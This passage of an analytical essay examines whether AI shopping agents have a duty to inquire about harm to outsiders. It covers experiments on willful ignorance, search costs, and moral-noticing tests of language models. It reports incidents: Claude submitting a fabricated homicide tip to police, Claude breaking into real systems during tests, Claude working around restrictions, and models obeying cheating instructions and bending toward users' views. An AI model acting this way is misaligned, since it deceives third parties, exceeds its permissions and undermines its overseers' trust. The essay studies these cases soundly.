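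Kolt comes closer to her position. He argues that making an agent serve one user reliably is too narrow an aim because it ignores harm to everybody else. His example is an agent that runs an online business and buys products with an egregious environmental impact. Agency law has long recognised that people who delegate do more, and so expose the public to more risk. Kolt concludes that developers should not aim for "single-minded loyalty", though he leaves open whose interests agents should serve and how to weigh them. He also doubts that penalties would deter agents, since the threat of a penalty affects a program only if somebody has built the penalty into the program's goals. Liability therefore has to work mainly through the companies and people behind the program.

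To hold them to account, a court has to know what happened. Kolt sees an advantage over human agents here, because software can keep a detailed record of everything it does. A log could show whether the bee warning was on the page, whether the agent raised the question of hives, and whether someone had switched off the lookup a month earlier. Kolt discusses proposals for such logs and for identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved. At present, outsiders know little about how the leading companies design and test their systems. Before the log could help the neighbour, she would have to find out that an agent had placed the order, and she would need a right to see the log.

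## Whether people and AI systems look when looking is cheap

Economists have tested whether people stay ignorant to save themselves trouble, as courts and philosophers seem to assume when they ask how much trouble it would have taken to find something out. In these experiments, a large minority of people don't click a button that would show them, for free, a fact about somebody else's interests.

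### People who decline free information

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the best-known of these experiments in 2007. One participant, the decider, chooses between two options that each pay the decider and a stranger. Option A always pays the decider $6, and option B always pays the decider $5. The stranger's payment depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game the decider is in.

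| Option | If their interests conflict | If their interests match |
|---|---|---|
| A | Decider $6, stranger $1 | Decider $6, stranger $5 |
| B | Decider $5, stranger $5 | Decider $5, stranger $1 |

The decider doesn't know whether their interests conflict with the stranger's but can find out with one click. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of deciders chose an option without clicking. In a comparison group that knew from the start that their interests conflicted, about three quarters gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. When deciders had to click to learn of a conflict, a little over a third of those who faced one gave up the dollar.

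Some of the people who didn't click had no use for the information. Choosing B in a conflict costs $1 and adds 4w, where w is the stranger weight, so it is worthwhile only when w is above a quarter. Above that level, clicking is worth 2w − 0.5 dollars, or $1.50 to someone who counts the stranger equally. Anyone below it would take A in either version and gains nothing by clicking. About a quarter of the comparison group behaved this way. If the same was true of the other deciders, indifference explains roughly 26 of the 44 percentage points. The remaining 18 points are people who would have been generous if they had known, but didn't click. This split is very rough because the original groups were small.

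A 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues pooled many of the later, larger experiments and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everybody received it. Grossman and Hua obtained figures for 14 of the studies in that meta-analysis that used Dana's game. In those, 1,492 of 3,332 people (45%) stayed ignorant. The rate ranged from 16% to 73% and was above a third in 11 of the 14 studies.

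The result has held up with students and online workers, on paper and on screens, and with charities in place of strangers. Replications published since the meta-analysis, including a cross-cultural one, have also found it. But some Norwegian samples and some experiments on donations and trust showed no effect. In pilot studies, small changes to the wording of the question had large effects on how many people looked.

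### What this does to cost as an excuse

According to Grossman and Hua, price is among the best-understood influences on whether people look. People avoid information less when it is cheaper, and more when they are short of time. But many people stay ignorant even when information is free, and in some experiments they did so even when ignorance cost them money. So the first factual premise of the argument from cheap information, that cost is what keeps people from knowing about strangers, is at best partly true.

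The excuse can still be valid despite this finding. Suppose Samuel wouldn't have read a report on the potato farms in 1958 even if somebody had left it on his doormat. Finding out for himself would have taken a day in a library. That isn't why he was ignorant, but it may still have been too much to ask of him. Similarly, someone who already planned to skip a meeting has a good excuse if the trains stop running. We might think less of Samuel because he would have ignored the report, but he didn't fail to do anything he could reasonably have been expected to do.

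The experiments do undermine the hope that people will start looking once looking is easy. Grossman and Hua note that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may account for a sizeable share of the ignorance. That share would be closer to neglect than to affected ignorance, so we can't assume that everyone who leaves the button unclicked has a guilty conscience. In one sense, players also have it easier than real shoppers, because players see on the screen that a stranger's payoff is hidden. Shoppers get no such notice and are often deeply ignorant.

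Whether people look depends heavily on how the choice is presented. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when the game revealed the payoffs unless they opted out. In a more recent experiment, putting the decision to look on a separate screen from the choice of payoffs also reduced ignorance substantially. A company that builds a shopping agent decides how to present the choice for all its users. If the agent checks for hives by default and shows the result beside the price, a user who doesn't want to know has to make an effort to avoid seeing it.

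### What an AI agent's search costs and how often it is right

An AI agent has no self-image to protect, so the price of a search matters more for it than for a person. When Anthropic opened web search to developers in May 2025, it charged $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the usual price of the text the model read. A single search therefore cost only about a cent before the reading, though a long investigation with hundreds of pages to read can cost dollars.

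Accuracy is harder to establish. It has been measured best in the profiling studies, where the most accurate AI system got about 7% of its facts about a person wrong. At that rate, about eight of the answers to Samuel's 120 weekly questions about his groceries would be wrong, and he would not know which. The rate may well be higher for supply chains. Researchers can check a profile with the person it describes, but to check an answer about forced labour on a farm, they need somebody who knows what happens there. Without that person, they can test only whether the agent repeated what the documents said.

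A later search partly checked the accuracy of one very large search for harm to outsiders. In 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests to find out whether its Claude models had ever broken into real computer systems during the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company relied on an AI agent to do the searching so that it could report quickly, and that the scan found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the company noticed a set the agent had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

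The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No group of human readers could have covered so much material in a few weeks, so AI does make large inquiries easier. But the earlier search had missed some transcripts, and its results could not have revealed the omission. An agent makes the same kind of mistake when it reports "no hives found" after consulting one of two local registers.

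Users also need an agent to report its search honestly. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including claiming to have finished a task that was not done. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight, but this comparison doesn't measure how often an agent says it checked a register when it didn't.

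So the second factual premise, that AI agents can learn their effects on strangers cheaply and accurately, has stronger support for "cheaply" than for "accurately". It is best supported where an agent consults a maintained record, and nobody has shown that it holds for the labour used to produce a bag of potatoes.

### Whether models notice what needs checking

An agent benefits from an easy, accurate search only if it thinks to make it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested several relevant skills. They gave six language models short moral cases and asked which features mattered, how much and why, what the right conclusion was, and what further information might be relevant. Lay people answered the same questions. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without having to give their own verdict on the case.

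The first experiment used 12 cases from published research. Four of the models, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did significantly better than lay people at naming missing information. Kilov and colleagues estimated with a statistical model that judges would prefer these four models' answers to the human ones in only 54% to 56% of comparisons. No model did significantly worse than people on anything the experiment measured.

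Published cases make the task easier because they omit irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" that make the moral issue obvious. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded language and scattered the important facts among irrelevant ones. Three models were now significantly worse than lay people at picking out what mattered. Judges would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers to theirs in about 41% of comparisons, Gemini's in 45% and DeepSeek's in 47%. Professional philosophers did no better than the lay people.

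In the second experiment, Gemini was still better than people at naming missing information but worse at spotting what mattered. An agent like Gemini might ask many sensible questions about a garden and still overlook the one line about the neighbour's honey. Newer models showed a similar weakness in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, where they often asked about the wrong facts.

These results don't show that people generally notice more than machines. Kilov and colleagues compared the models' answers with the best of several lay answers to each case, not with an average one. The judges may also have reacted to style. All 12 cases in each experiment were dilemmas between individuals. The instructions asked every model what else it would want to know, so the experiments didn't test whether a model would raise a question unprompted. The models are also now several generations old.

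Results from newer tests are mixed. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asks Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 Pro for advice on a dilemma. All four models ignored irrelevant remarks. But reordering the user's reasons for and against an action changed the models' judgment in 13% to 22% of cases, and spreading the reasons over several messages changed it in 10% to 24%.

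The irrelevant remarks in that study were mostly small talk, such as comments about the weather, in a separate message. Those are much easier to ignore than a detail within the story, so the result doesn't show that newer models have overcome the weakness Kilov and colleagues found. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional passage, such as a description of a foul smell, before each moral question. In clear-cut cases, unpleasant passages made one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral option. But most of the models they tested were small, and agents that handle people's money usually run on larger ones.

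Another finding by Tennant and colleagues bears more directly on loyalty. When users said which way they were leaning, the models' judgments shifted in that direction, by up to 6.5% on average, and so did the reasons they gave. A user who says she thinks she should spray today may therefore get slightly more encouragement than the facts support. A shift of that size wouldn't often change a purchase, but it favours the user over the neighbour, who is never part of the conversation.

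Both of the 2026 studies give the model a moral question to answer, but an agent working through a shopping list isn't given one. The tests closest to its situation are still those where assistants had to infer a task's unstated requirements, such as letting emergency calls through, and those tests mostly concern what the user needs.

### Language models in the hidden-payoff game

Tony Hua, who co-wrote the review of the human experiments, has designed a study in which a language model is the decider. *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* (Hua, 2026) starts from a leading explanation of why people decline free information, which is that they want to act selfishly and still think well of themselves. Hua thinks a language model lacks a moral self-concept and so should have no motive to avoid the button, and therefore predicts that it won't avoid it.

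The model plays under several sets of instructions. In one it is told only to complete the task, in another to maximise the decider's money, and in a third to follow widely accepted norms of fairness. In others it is told that the norms are unclear or that observers will judge the decision. It is never told whether to reveal the payoffs. In a control condition both payments go to the decider, so no stranger is involved. Hua will count the model as avoiding information for moral cover only if it both reveals the payoffs less often when a stranger is involved than in the control condition and takes the selfish option more often when the payoffs are hidden than when it can see them.

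Requiring both is a sensible precaution. If a model is told to maximise the decider's money, the information helps it do so when both payments go to the decider, but not when the other payment goes to a stranger. The model would therefore look less often when a stranger is involved, simply because it was following instructions. But it would take the selfish option whether or not it could see the payoffs, so it would fail the second requirement.

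The planned sample is small for the effect size Hua cares about. Each combination of instructions and conditions gets 40 runs, rising to 80 if the first results differ by at least 10 percentage points or remain unclear. If the model looks about half the time, chance alone can easily produce a 20-point gap between two sets of 40 runs. The design would work much better if the model almost always or almost never looked.

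Hua also plans to ask 100 to 150 people to judge finished decisions, some by deciders who knew the payoffs and some by deciders who had declined to look. In the description of the design, Hua predicts that people will blame the ignorant deciders less than the informed ones, but the formal list of hypotheses has the opposite prediction. An experiment by Björn Bartling, Florian Engl and Roberto Weber found that ignorance can still protect people from blame, which would give a shop a reason to keep its agents from looking.

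In March 2026 Hua added a study of human deciders, with versions in which fairness costs more or selfishness does more harm. The registry entry, last updated by Hua on 30 April 2026, lists the project as in development, with an end date of 31 December, and gives no results. Even a clear finding that a model always clicks would only partly answer the question of whether models inquire, because the button alerts the model that there is something to find out. An agent buying pesticide has to think of checking without that prompt.

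### Users who would rather set a goal

Whether an agent looks also depends on what its user asks for, and some users may prefer that it not look. In 2025 Zoe Rahwan, Nils Köbis and colleagues published 13 experiments in *Nature*, with more than 8,000 participants, on what happens when people let a machine act for them. In the main task, described in Neuroscience News' *When Machines Become Our Moral Loophole*, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine do it.

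| How participants reported the roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for what the machine should report | About 75% |
| By choosing data to train the machine on | About half |
| By setting a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

With the goal setting, participants moved a seven-point slider and never had to say that the machine should lie. Between a third and a half of those who cheated this way chose maximum profit. The others chose an intermediate setting, which the researchers also counted as dishonest. A few participants may have seen an intermediate setting as a harmless compromise, but the difference from 95% is too large for that to explain much of it.

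"Order the cheapest effective pesticide" is a similarly vague goal. Most people who type it intend no harm, and the experiments were not about them, since everyone in the die-roll task knew what an honest report would be. The experiments still bear on a duty to inquire because people were much less willing to write a rule such as "report a six whenever I roll a one" than to set a goal by turning a slider towards profit. An agent that finds the hives and asks the user whether to go ahead gives her a choice more like writing the rule, because she has to approve the order explicitly if she still wants it.

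This might make some users choose an agent that doesn't ask. Asking would also do little good if the agent acted on any answer it got, and the experiments gave some reason to worry that it would. When participants wrote instructions that openly asked for cheating, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time in the die-roll task, compared with 42% for human agents who stood to earn a bonus by complying. In a tax-reporting game, the figures were 61% and 26%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 showed the same pattern. Explicitly telling the model not to cheat in that particular task worked best, and more so than general encouragement to behave ethically. Those models are old, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, a model that has every relevant fact can do the wrong thing because its user asked it to.

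### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up sighting connected with a real, unsolved killing. In an automated test, Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of the pages was about a homicide and had a form for tips. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on several kinds of misbehaviour.

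The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". It named a street that appeared on the page and asked the police to get in touch, but left the name and contact fields blank. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing the company's report, adds that the page contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive", but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

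A search would have added very little to the information the model already had. The model had never been on a street in Philadelphia, so it needed no outside source to establish that the sighting was false. The page showed that the case was an unsolved homicide and that the form invited information about it. That alone made it easy to identify who could suffer: detectives who might waste time, a family waiting for news, and perhaps an innocent person who had been on that street.

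The best argument that Claude lacked the relevant knowledge comes from Anthropic's explanation. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task". If so, Claude may have treated the form as a sample and not realized that anyone would read what it sent. It could have corrected this factual mistake without any searching, by looking at the page and briefly considering who would receive the message.

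Anthropic could test whether the mistake was of this kind by rerunning the task many times with a copy of the page on a closed system. Half of the runs would include a sentence saying that real detectives read every tip. If the false sightings disappeared in those runs, the model had failed to notice a fact that would have changed what it did. If they continued, knowing that fact would not have helped, and the fault would lie in how the model weighs strangers' interests against finishing a task.

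Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to what it calls persistence. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. This fits other cases in the report, such as Claude getting at data behind a fee, but it fits the tip less well because nothing was blocking the model. Claude had permission to act on the page and a general warning against destructive acts, but no instruction that covered lying to the police. Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that real users give vague tasks every day.

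In other cases a missing fact did matter. Novaknown describes a related test in which Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step. Several times Claude submitted the form by mistake because it expected a confirmation page to follow. Claude was trying to follow the instruction but was wrong about what a button did, much like John with the treadmill. Reading the button's label or the site's instructions might have prevented this, and where those were unclear, stopping one step early would have done no harm.

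The four break-ins that Anthropic found in its transcripts are harder to classify. The company's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude could perhaps have discovered the decisive fact, that the computers belonged to real organisations, by looking up an address. But whoever sets the task can undermine that check, because a model told that everything around it is simulated may take a real company's website for part of the exercise. A duty to inquire would be hard for an agent to meet if it had to include doubting its principal. The people running the test could have met such a duty much more easily, by trying the connection before they started.

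Information about the false tip was also easy for Anthropic to get, since the transcript was in its own logs from 18 July, but the company took 72 days to find it. According to Novaknown, Anthropic began reviewing old tests that month, starting with the cybersecurity ones and leaving lower-risk tasks such as random web pages until last, so it reached the tip on 28 September. Putting the most dangerous tests first was reasonable. The further nine days Anthropic took to tell the police are harder to defend, because by then it knew about the tip. The company says it told them as soon as its technical review was complete, but it had shut the test down on the day it found the tip.

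The police had the tip in their records for all 81 days, but their software had marked the notification as spam, and nobody read it. Officers found it within about a day once Anthropic told them what to look for.
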